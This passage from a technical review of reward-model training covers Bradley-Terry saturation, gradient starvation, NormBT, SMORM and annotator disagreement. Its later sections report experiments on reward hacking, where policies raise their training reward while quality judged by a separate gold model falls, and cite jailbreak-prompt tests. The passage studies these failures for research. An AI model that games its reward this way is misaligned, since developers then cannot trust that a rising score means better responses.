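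Pairs in which the attributes conflict are more useful than any transformation. If only 50 of 10,000 pairs have one response that is clearly safer and another that is clearly more helpful, adding 500 pairs of that type will do more to help estimate the two weights separately than adding 10,000 ordinary ones. The developer has to write or find the conflicting pairs and pay people to label them.

### Saturation and gradient starvation

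The factor $1-\sigma(m)$ in the Bradley-Terry gradient falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.047 at a margin of 3. Once the other heads give a pair a margin of 3, the pair therefore changes the safety weight less than a tenth as much as it did at the start.

For a fixed set of weights and labels with enough contradictions, saturation slows the fit without biasing it, because the loss is convex and smaller steps don't move its minimum. Saturated pairs also add less than a fifth of the curvature they would at margin zero, so they provide less information about the weights and leave some extra noise in the fit.

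On separable data the effect can be permanent. Suppose the chosen response scores 1 higher on helpfulness in every pair and 1 higher on safety in a tenth of them, with equal safety scores in the rest. The rejected response is never safer, but helpfulness alone already ranks every pair correctly. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches the direction with the largest minimum margin, which in this case puts no weight on safety. The safety weight keeps growing but shrinks as a fraction of the helpfulness weight.

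Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, called this gradient starvation and analysed it in a small neural network. In their setting, every example of a class contains one feature, and a fraction $\lambda$ also contains another. Both features are perfectly reliable signs of the class. Training stops when the network reaches a chosen confidence on the common feature. They proved that the network's log-odds on the rare feature alone are then at most $\lambda$ times its log-odds on the common one. If the rare feature appears in 10% of examples and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network is at most 72% confident on the rare feature alone.

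They also trained a network to tell cats from dogs after brightening all the dog pictures and darkening all the cat pictures. It classified every modified test picture correctly, but only 43.2% of the originals, which is worse than guessing. Brightness alone was enough to separate the modified pictures, so the network could do well in training with almost no learning about what the animals look like.

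Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, formally defined the idea. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a linear approximation of a neural network, trained with the logistic loss and a penalty on squared parameters, when two features have unequal strength and their learning is coupled. The result applies once training has converged, so more training doesn't help.

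Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises the size of the network's output instead of its parameters. For a reward model, the output on a pair is the margin, and the loss becomes

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2}m^2.$$

This discourages large margins, so pairs keep producing sizeable updates. In a weighted sum of uncorrelated heads whose differences average close to zero, the penalty is almost the same as an ordinary one on standardised scores. For the safety head fitted alone in the rarity example, the two are exactly equal, and a margin penalty of $0.005m^2$ would also give a weight of 2.51. The method therefore adds little beyond standardising when the weights are fixed, but could be useful for a gating network or heads still in training.

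Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on images, not reward models. In one experiment, a network classified celebrity photographs as blond or dark-haired. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data, and the network could do well by relying on signs of gender. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The researchers tuned four settings to get this result. A method that used group labels reached 88% on the worst group with a similar average. Reward model developers usually have such labels, because they know which attributes they are scoring. Giving more weight to pairs from a neglected group may therefore work better for them.

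Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, describe a similar problem in training an image generator with a Bradley-Terry loss on five attributes. If the model becomes confident about one attribute, $\sigma(m)$ approaches 1 and the gradient for all five vanishes. To counter this, they use reward dropout, which hides randomly chosen attributes during training so that the model can't always rely on the easiest one. The table gives the share of images that beat the original generator's on each measure.

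| | Visual appeal | Match to the text prompt | Average of six measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 96.0% | 49.2% | 80.1% |
| Dropout rate of 0.1 | 93.5% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Full method | 91.8% | 57.6% | 81.1% |

Without dropout, the match to the prompt was no better than the original generator's. With dropout, the match improved by eight points and visual appeal fell by four. Jang and colleagues plausibly attribute this to visual appeal dominating the gradient, but the same numbers would appear if there were a trade-off between the two qualities and dropout shifted the balance.

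Some changes to the loss make saturation worse. Miao and colleagues multiply the loss on each pair by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. This focuses training on pairs that the reward model gets wrong, which helps a head that can correct them, but it further reduces the updates from pairs that other features already rank correctly. The fitted probabilities also no longer match how often annotators make each choice, so a developer can't infer the annotators' trade-offs from them.

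### Minimum weights

A developer can also set a minimum weight for an attribute. This works for any of the causes above, and it suits developers who want an attribute to count for more than annotators think it should. The loss remains convex, so the fit still finds the best weights for the other attributes.

A minimum on an attribute's raw weight does little to guarantee its influence on the reward. If the safety weight stays at its minimum of 1 while the helpfulness weight rises from 2 to 4 after a new round of labelling, a point of safety offsets only a quarter of a point of helpfulness, down from half a point. Setting the minimum as a ratio to the other weights, on standardised scores, avoids this. If the heads are still in training, their scores also need a fixed scale. Otherwise gradient descent can lower the loss by shrinking the safety scores, and the safety head loses influence even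 though its weight stays at the minimum.

The drawback is that the reward fits the annotators' choices less closely. The developer should first check that the head works, as with the hospital's privacy head.

### Checks for under-weighting

The easiest check is to calculate each head's influence, using the root mean square of its score differences as their typical size. In the rarity example without a penalty, helpfulness has an influence of 0.85 and safety only 0.29. Those figures cover all pairs, but the responses differ in safety in only 1% of them. In that 1%, safety moves the margin by 2.94. A rare attribute can therefore look unimportant on average but decide nearly every pair where the responses differ in it, so the developer should calculate influence on those pairs separately.

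Removing a head and refitting the others shows how much the reward depends on it, but averaging the loss over all pairs can hide a head that matters on only a few. Dropping the safety head raises the average loss by 0.005, compared with 0.082 for helpfulness, but the increase is 0.49 on the pairs that differ in safety. When two heads are correlated, removing either one changes little if the other can replace it, so the developer has to remove both at once to see what they contribute together.

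A developer who looks only at the ranking can't detect under-weighting with test pairs that differ in only one attribute, like the hospital's. In such pairs, any positive weight, whether 0.36 or 2.94, puts the safer response first. The margin is more informative. If annotators choose the safer response in 95% of these pairs but the reward model predicts 59%, the weight is too small.

Pezeshki and colleagues found the same limitation with networks that sorted handwritten digits into low and high. Colour predicted the answer in training but was misleading in testing. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with spectral decoupling. Both scored 9.4% on test images with colour but no digit, so both had learned to use colour. On images with both colour and digit, the ordinary network scored about 24% and the other about 67%. Only the images where the two features conflicted showed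 how much each network relied on the digit.

A developer can do the same with responses by holding the safety gap at 1 and gradually making the less safe response more helpful. In the example, annotators who follow the unpenalised weights switch to the less safe response once it leads by about 0.7 on helpfulness. The reward with penalised weights starts to favour it at a lead of 0.18. The difference between these two leads measures the under-weighting in units of helpfulness, regardless of the scale of the weights. Each step needs enough labels to estimate how often annotators choose each response, so the check is practical for a few important attributes but expensive for all 19 of ArmoRM's.

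## Training the language model with the pairwise loss

When the heads are frozen, the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts only the weights that combine the attribute scores, and a developer can run the fit until it converges. In an ordinary reward model, the loss also trains the backbone, adjusting billions of parameters, often in a single pass through the data. With a single pass, each pair updates the model only once, so the size of that update matters more than in a convex fit.

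### How distance affects an update

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, worked out what determines the size of the change. Let $h_c$ and $h_r$ be the backbone's vectors for the chosen and rejected responses, and $w$ the weights of the score head, so that the margin is $m = w^\top(h_c - h_r)$. The gradient for the score head is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,(h_c - h_r),$$

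and its length is

$$\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\lVert h_c - h_r\rVert.$$

The first factor is the prediction error, which shrinks as the margin grows. The second is the distance between the backbone's representations of the two responses.

Suppose the reward model misranks two pairs by the same amount, giving each a margin of −1 and a prediction error of 0.73. If their distances are 1 and 10, the updates have lengths of 0.73 and 7.3. A pair with a distance of 20 produces a larger update than the close pair even if the reward model already ranks it correctly by a margin of 3, because 0.047 × 20 = 0.95. A small step on the score head also changes a pair's own margin in proportion to the square of its distance, so the margin of the pair at distance 10 moves 100 times as far as that of the pair at distance 1.

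Nearly all the parameters are in the backbone, and for these Xie and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the gradient. Assuming that two responses with similar vectors also have similar derivatives with respect to the backbone's parameters, the gradient is at most a constant times the prediction error times the distance between the vectors. This doesn't show that distant pairs produce large updates, so Xie and colleagues also measured the correlation between gradient size and distance, leaving out the prediction error. It was 0.93 for Gemma 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 after some training.

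Among pairs with nearly the same margin, the gradient grew with distance. Of the four RewardBench categories, Reasoning had the smallest average gradient and the smallest average distance. The average distance was much larger for Safety and Chat pairs.

The reason is that the two responses in a coding pair can be almost identical. In one task, the prompt asks for a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number $n$. The responses differ by only one letter, because the correct one tests whether the candidate factor `j` is prime and the other tests whether `n` is. In a typical safety pair, one response refuses and the other complies, so they have few words in common.

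Xie and colleagues call this a bias, although the gradient is correct for the Bradley-Terry loss. Training reduces the loss fastest by working on the pairs that the backbone already separates well, so it may end before the reward model has learned much from the close pairs.

### Dividing by the distance

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies the loss on each pair by a factor that shrinks as the distance grows:

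$$L = -\frac{\mu}{\lVert h_c - h_r\rVert + \epsilon}\,\log\sigma(m).$$

Here $\mu$ is a running average of the distances in recent batches, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A pair at the average distance keeps its usual weight, and a pair at a tenth of that distance counts ten times as much. Training treats the factor as a constant, so gradient descent can't lower the loss simply by pushing all the vectors apart.

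The running average $\mu$ is essential because the scale of the backbone's vectors drifts during training, and without $\mu$ that drift changes the effective size of every step. In one test, the version without it averaged 67.8 on RewardBench, compared with 72.2 for the ordinary loss.

Xie and colleagues trained two backbones on each of two datasets, both with 80,000 pairs. One is a sample of Unified-Feedback, which pools several public preference datasets, and the other is a curated set from the makers of Skywork-Reward. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in per cent, with the ordinary loss first and NormBT second.

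| Backbone and data | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 40.4 → 39.8 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 75.4 → 80.7 | 72.2 → 73.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 49.9 → 49.8 | 81.7 → 84.2 | 71.7 → 76.9 | 74.7 → 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 73.4 → 73.5 | 82.4 → 82.5 | 77.5 → 80.7 | 78.6 → 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 78.3 → 78.7 | 89.9 → 88.8 | 67.1 → 74.6 | 80.3 → 81.5 |

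(The paper prints 75.2 as the ordinary loss's average in the second row, but its four category scores average 74.7.)

Reasoning improved in every row, by 5.3 points on average, and the other categories changed little on the whole. When the researchers repeated the Gemma experiment with five random seeds and half the data, Reasoning rose by 5.2 ± 2.1 points and Safety fell by 0.2 ± 0.5. The Reasoning gain is therefore probably real, and it appears in the category where the theory predicts it. For Chat-Hard, the choice of data mattered far more than the loss. Switching Gemma from Unified-Feedback to the Skywork data raised its Chat-Hard score by 33 points.

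Gradient clipping, a much simpler change that limits the size of any single update, raised Gemma's Reasoning score from 75.4 to 78.0 on Unified-Feedback, nearly half of NormBT's gain. The scaled loss from HelpSteer2-Preference, which gives clear preferences more weight, did about as well on Reasoning with Gemma but helped less with Llama. All of these runs used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Adam rescales the update for each parameter, so NormBT's benefit could be larger or smaller with it.

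Results on newer test sets are mixed. On RewardBench 2, NormBT raised a Gemma reward model's average score from 30.1 to 34.2, with the largest gain on following precise instructions (23.8 to 31.9). On RM-Bench, accuracy on mathematics rose by 1.8 points, but accuracy on code stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. The paper's main examples are code pairs, so the correction evidently doesn't help with every kind of small coding error.

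Dividing by the distance also magnifies the effect of bad labels. If two responses are near-duplicates and the annotator picked one at random, the backbone places them close together and NormBT gives the meaningless label extra weight. Unified-Feedback and the Skywork data contain few such pairs, partly because the researchers filtered out pairs with identical ratings. A developer with noisier labels would need to filter them similarly or cap the factor.

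Xie and colleagues also tested NormBT in best-of-N selection, with up to 402 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, gave higher scores to the responses picked with NormBT. They did not train a language model on the reward, and RewardBench can miss effects that appear only in reinforcement learning. Hong and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, add a penalty that keeps the rewards in each batch centred on zero. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, this penalty left the RewardBench average unchanged. But when Hong and colleagues trained a language model with it, responses became 40% shorter and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge, rose by 7%.

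### Attributes that show in small differences

The experiments in *When Distance Distracts* compare task categories using single-head reward models, so any conclusion about attributes is an inference. If the mechanism is general, a reward model trained on overall preferences will be slow to learn qualities that usually depend on a few words, such as a correct date or the right sign in an equation. It will learn faster about tone, length and refusals, which change most of the text.

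Pairs for the same attribute can differ a lot or very little. In safety, one response often refuses and the other complies, but an unsafe response can also differ from the safe one by a single character, as when it gives a child's dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg. The distance between the backbone's vectors is what matters, and it need not match how subtle the difference seems to people. For example, the Chat-Hard pairs differ subtly in quality, yet they are farther apart than the Reasoning pairs, and NormBT barely affected them.

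A developer could test the inference with HelpSteer2 by selecting pairs that differ widely on one attribute and little on the others, then comparing the average distance for each attribute. If correctness pairs are much closer than verbosity pairs, the backbone may not learn to separate correct from incorrect responses. Raising the weight on correctness afterwards would then do little good, because both kinds of response would get nearly the same correctness score.

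Training a head on ratings doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two responses have almost the same vector but correctness ratings of 4 and 1, and the head predicts 2.5 for both. The errors are equal and opposite, so the two updates to the head nearly cancel, leaving a net update that is again proportional to the distance between the vectors.

### One backbone with two losses

SMORM, the reward model proposed in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, uses both kinds of data. A single backbone $f$ feeds an overall head with weights $w_S$, trained on preference labels, and a set of attribute heads with weights $W_M$, trained by regression on ratings $a$. The total loss is

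$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top (f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{rated}}\Big[\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y) - a\rVert^2\Big].$$

The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets. The loss contains no attribute weights, so the attribute heads influence the overall head only by changing the backbone they share. After training, a developer can use as the reward the overall head's score, the unweighted average of the attribute heads' scores, or the average of those two values. With HelpSteer2's attributes, the unweighted average gives verbosity the same weight as correctness.

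The researchers argue that each loss improves the other. Training on ratings makes the backbone's vectors reflect several qualities, which should make the overall head harder to exploit. Preference labels are easier to collect in large numbers, and they help the backbone place good and bad responses correctly, which should help the attribute heads.

Their first theorem says that, for every response,

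$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\,r(x,y) - \varepsilon,$$

where $r$ is the overall head's score, $s_k$ are the scores of the $K$ attribute heads, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The theorem assumes that the backbone's vectors are bounded in length and vary in every direction, that both heads have converged, and that the attribute ratings, taken together, tend to rise with the overall score. The last assumption is usually reasonable, given how often attributes are correlated.

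The bound offers less protection than it seems to. It covers only the average, so one attribute can collapse while the others compensate. For example, scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3 satisfy a lower limit of 1. Nothing keeps $\varepsilon$ small, and a large $\varepsilon$ may make the limit too low to matter. The proof also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss with a squared loss, which gives the same direction for $w_S$ only in special cases, such as normally distributed differences. Most importantly, it treats the backbone's vectors as fixed. The bound would also hold for attribute heads fitted later to a frozen backbone, so it doesn't show that joint training helps.

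The second theorem addresses joint training. It uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's parameters. The ratings add information about the backbone, which lowers the variance of the estimated parameters and makes the scores more accurate. The theorem assumes that one set of backbone parameters is right for both tasks and that there is enough data for the estimates to be nearly unbiased. Because the model has billions of parameters and only tens of thousands of examples, the theorem is a reason to expect a benefit rather than a guarantee.

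The experiments support this more directly. The table shows average RewardBench scores for reward models trained on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, on HelpSteer2's ratings, or on both.

| Head used and backbone | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Overall head, Gemma 2B | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Overall head, Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| Average of attribute heads, Gemma 2B | 55.8 | 65.4 |
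| Average of attribute heads, Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training also uses more data, so these gains don't isolate the effect of combining the losses. In an experiment that comes closer to doing so, the researchers turned HelpSteer2's own ratings into preference labels, which required no new annotation, and trained a Llama 3.2 3B backbone with both losses. The average of the attribute heads rose from 51.3 to 56.8. Reasoning accounted for the gain, rising from 54.2 to 73.3, while Chat fell from 55.8 to 50.7. This is some evidence that the pairwise loss itself helps, although both averages are close to guessing.

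The overall head also ranked unfamiliar data better than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. After training on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback along with HelpSteer2, it agreed with the labels in HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, 83.2% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the ordinary model. On MT-Bench, a set of human judgments about conversations, the figures were 73.4% and 71.2%. An 8-billion-parameter SMORM with a gating network matched ArmoRM on RewardBench using 20,000 rated responses instead of 585,000.

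### Optimising against a reward that misses an attribute

A ranking test shows how a reward model handles responses that already exist. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy, as researchers call the language model in training, and with it the responses. Let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The policy that achieves the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

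$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the attribute scores of the starting model's responses to a prompt are jointly normal, the average score on attribute $k$ changes by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_k, s_j).$$

An attribute with zero weight therefore still changes unless it is uncorrelated with the total reward. Suppose helpfulness and safety both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.5. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, helpfulness rises by 2 and safety falls by 0.8, because less safe responses tend to get higher rewards. An attribute can get worse even with a positive weight. A weight of 0.2 on safety only halves the fall, and safety stops falling when its weight reaches 0.4.

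The SMORM researchers tested this kind of failure with a Gemma 2B policy. They trained the reward models on the Skywork pairs, adding HelpSteer2's ratings for SMORM, and took the policy's prompts from Unified-Feedback, so the prompts differed from those the reward models had seen. They optimised the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and separately used best-of-N selection with up to 405 responses. As in Xie and colleagues' test, a larger reward model trained on Unified-Feedback served as the "gold" measure of quality. They removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which makes flaws in the reward easier to exploit than in ordinary practice.

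Reward hacking raises the reward without improving quality, so here it would appear as a rising training reward and a falling gold score. Two earlier remedies each failed one test. With GRM, which keeps training the reward model to write text, gold scores rose under PPO but fell in best-of-N selection. With ODIN, which separates length from quality, they fell under PPO but rose in best-of-N selection. Gold scores rose in both tests with SMORM's overall head. Training the overall and attribute models separately and adding their scores worked under PPO, but did worse than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in best-of-N selection, apparently because the separate attribute model was weak. When the researchers switched the reward models to Mistral 7B, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model showed no clear reward hacking, so the failure depends partly on a small backbone.

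The paper presents these results as curves. It reports win rates only for a setting in which the reward model's training pairs and the policy's prompts both came from Unified-Feedback. In that setting, GPT-4o compared the trained policies' responses to 500 prompts. With the smaller dataset, policies trained with SMORM's overall head beat those trained with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward 75.7% of the time and lost 23.8% of the time. With the larger dataset, they won 71.3% of the time and lost 28.0%.

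For the unfamiliar prompts, the researchers also tracked the policy's scores on HelpSteer2's five attributes. As the policy trained on the ordinary Bradley-Terry reward, its scores for complexity and verbosity rose, while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. This is the most direct measurement of a policy getting worse on attributes that its reward does not adequately account for. With SMORM's overall head as the reward, all five scores rose.

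The second result is partly circular because SMORM's own attribute heads supplied these scores, so the reward and the measurement share a backbone. A policy that exploits a flaw in that backbone could raise all five scores without writing better responses. The result for the ordinary reward is more convincing because that reward comes from a separate reward model and the gold scores also show a drop in quality. Human ratings of the five attributes would show whether the responses improved.

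Experiments that remove part of a hand-designed reward show the same kind of loss. *Identify, Classify, Act* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to decide which instructions in outside data it should follow. The model complied too often when trained without the reward for rejecting harmful instructions, and refused too often without the reward for following harmless ones. *AeSlides* (2026) trains a language model to lay out presentation slides, and removing any of its four rewards significantly worsened the quality that reward covered. Some qualities were positively related, so rewarding good use of white space also improved visual balance. The covariance formula predicts both the loss from removing a reward and the improvement in related qualities.

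Other cases involve qualities that no reward measured. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), an image generator trained on a single reward often produced simplified pictures with missing backgrounds. Training on several rewards delayed such shortcuts but didn't prevent them, and the paper recommends stopping training early. In one of four configurations in *You Only Judge Once* (2026), a model that answers questions about images hallucinated 39.6% of the time before reinforcement learning and 52.1% afterwards. A lower learning rate and a penalty 25 times as strong reduced the rate to 38.5%, but the model's open-ended answers were still worse than the starting model's.

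A policy may not improve on an attribute even when the reward includes it with a sensible weight. GRPO, a popular alternative to PPO, samples several responses to a prompt and normalises each one's reward by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that if developers add the attribute rewards before this step, the one with the highest variance dominates the normalised score. Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Being one standard deviation above average on the first adds about 1.0 to a response's normalised score, while being equally far above average on the second adds about 0.1. The paper instead standardises each reward within the group before adding them.

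Standardising the rewards gives them the same spread, but some can still be easier to earn than others. According to *GDPO* (2026), if one objective is much easier than the others, the policy often concentrates on it whatever the weights are. Some developers therefore make the easier reward conditional on the harder one. For example, a coding model might earn the reward for a short solution only if the solution passes its tests, so it can't make up for a wrong answer by being brief.

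## What a pairwise label and a weighted sum leave out

Even with sensible weights and an accurate fit, two sources of error remain. A preference label records which response won, but not by how much, why, or whether the annotator overlooked something, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve this. A weighted sum discards the individual scores, so a response that fails badly on one attribute can tie with one that is acceptable on all of them. Better weights only partly solve this problem.

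### What one label records

A choice gives much more information about which of two things is better than about how much better it is. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measured this with data from a perception experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer (1 bit answers a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely), but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms usually record response times, so reward model developers could use them too, although the time an annotator spends on two texts also depends on their length.

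*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a probability for each rating from 1 to 9 instead of a single score. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is the chance that the chosen response gets the higher rating:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p_c(s) \sum_{t<s} p_r(t).$$

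Preference labels alone don't determine the level of the ratings, just as they don't determine the level of Bradley-Terry scores. The researchers therefore also label each response as good, normal or bad, and train the model to put most of the probability on ratings of 7–9 for good responses, 4–6 for normal ones and 1–3 for bad ones.

When the researchers replaced their loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter backbone, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points. On a role-playing test, the new model scored 68.1 without quality labels and 70.2 with them, compared with 66.3 for the Bradley-Terry model and 67.9 for a Bradley-Terry version with a margin term. Most of the labelled model's 2.3-point lead over the margin version therefore came from the labels. On general benchmarks, where an AI system assigned the quality labels and people made only simple corrections, the labels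 raised accuracy on one test of correctness by 1.1 to 2.1 points but lowered RewardBench scores by 0.2 to 2.4. The researchers suspect the AI labels were noisy.

The distribution can also show disagreement. If half the annotators would rate a response 2 and the other half would rate it 8, its distribution differs from that of a response everybody would rate 5. But the researchers use the average rating as the reward, which is 5 in both cases.

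A label also doesn't record which attribute decided the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* examines this in generative reward models, which write a critique of both responses before picking one. With only two possible answers, such a model can often pick the right response for the wrong reason. In one example, the annotator preferred an answer about the French Revolution because the other contained errors. The model picked the same answer but wrote that both were accurate and that this one was better structured. Training on the label alone would reward the model for valuing structure. On the HelpSteer3 data, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

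To address this, the researchers use the reasons that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote down. During training, the model receives a reward of 1 for the right choice and a bonus if the main points of its critique match the annotator's. A second model learns to predict this bonus for datasets without written reasons. Adding the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but the seven scores average 63.4%.) The effect was larger when the resulting reward was used to train a language model. According to four LLM judges, this model's responses won 52% of comparisons with those of a model trained on the label-only reward and lost 39%.

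Written reasons could also help a developer check attribute weights. If annotators mostly cite factual errors but the fitted margins depend mainly on the coherence head, the weights probably don't reflect what the annotators care about. None of these experiments tested this.

### When annotators want different things

Suppose that 60% of annotators care only about correctness and 40% care only about brevity, and that each chooses at random when two responses are equal on the attribute they care about. If response A is one point more correct than B and equally brief, the first group chooses A and the second splits evenly, so 80% choose A. If A is one point briefer and equally correct, 70% choose it. Fitting the weights to these two kinds of pair gives the log-odds of 80% and 70%, which are 1.39 for correctness and 0.85 for brevity.

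| Response A compared with B | Annotators who choose A | Prediction from the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point more correct, equally brief | 80% | 80% |
| Equally correct, 1 point briefer | 70% | 70% |
| 1 point better on both | 100% | 90% |
| 1 point more correct, 1 point less brief | 60% | 63% |
| 1 point more correct, 3 points less brief | 60% | 24% |

With the fitted weights, 1.64 points of brevity make up for one point of correctness, but neither group weighs them at that rate. The first group would not give up any correctness for brevity, and the second would give up any amount. In the last row, 60% still choose A because they ignore brevity, but the reward ranks B higher. Adding such pairs to the data would change the weights, but no fixed weights can reproduce every row.

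If the developer recorded who labelled each pair, they could fit separate weights for each group and decide openly how to combine them. Without that record, the pairwise labels may not even show that the groups exist. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses P, Q, R and the other 40% rank them R, Q, P. Every pair then splits 60–40, but a population spread over all six possible rankings can produce the same splits. Only full rankings would show that everyone puts Q second.

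Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed how a Bradley-Terry fit combines such differences. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. They proved that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, which here means a response's average share of wins against the other responses. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below it.

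The reason is visible in the gradient. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. If the data compare all pairs equally often and each response has its own free score, setting the derivative for response $a$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

When Bradley-Terry fits a separate score for each response, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, and a response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate. A weighted sum of attributes has fewer parameters, so it can't match every response's win rate. For each attribute, it instead matches the average lead that chosen responses have over rejected ones.

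The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, which makes A the Condorcet winner. But A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 70%, because B beats C every time. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, a failure that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also describes. Without C in the data, the fit would put A first. The 60% group could also get A ranked first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average win rate to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport preferences.

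B may still be the better choice in this example, since nobody ranks it last. A more serious problem is that the labels don't record how much each choice matters to the annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. If 80% of users find the information a small nuisance worth −1 and 20% find it worth 10, its average value is 1.2, but the fitted reward is higher for responses that omit it. The paper proves that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. The fitted ranking does match that ranking when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response.

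Regression on ratings does recover the average, which is an argument for training attribute heads this way. But regression assumes that one person's 4 means the same as another's. An average also gives great influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note can be dangerous.

In their experiment, the hidden context is the attribute itself. Some HH-RLHF annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained separate reward models on each part of the data and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a language model into answering a harmful request. They also trained a model that outputs a distribution of scores, similar to the one over ratings from 1 to 9. As a cautious reward, they used the 1st percentile of that distribution instead of its average.

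| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, distribution, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, distribution, bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score helps because a helpful but harmful response has a wide distribution. It wins under one set of instructions and loses under the other. Using the cautious score doesn't require a record of which instructions applied to which pair. A developer who has that record can train separate heads for helpfulness and harmlessness and choose how to combine them.

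### When annotators overlook a difference

If annotators split evenly between two responses, the Bradley-Terry model treats them as equally good. Xing describes another possibility, that one response is much better but the difference is hard to notice. Suppose two answers about a medicine read equally well, and one gives a dangerous dose. Annotators who don't check the dose will choose at random. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

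$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that the annotator would see after careful thought, $\beta$ measures attention, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a habit of picking the first response or a familiar format.

The labels depend only on the total, so they can't distinguish a small difference between responses from low annotator attention. Improving attention helps more than adding labels, because the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as $1/\beta^2$ as attention $\beta$ falls. An annotation team with a fifth of the attention needs about 25 times as many labels, and with zero attention no number of labels is enough.

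Whether any single reward can reproduce the choices depends on how attention varies. For three responses, let $\ell_{AB}$ be the log-odds that annotators choose A over B. If every log-odds is a difference between two scores, the sum around the cycle is

$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = (r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

Xing shows that a reward fits exactly if and only if the sum is zero around every cycle of compared responses. Equal attention on all pairs meets this condition because it only rescales the reward, but unequal attention usually does not.

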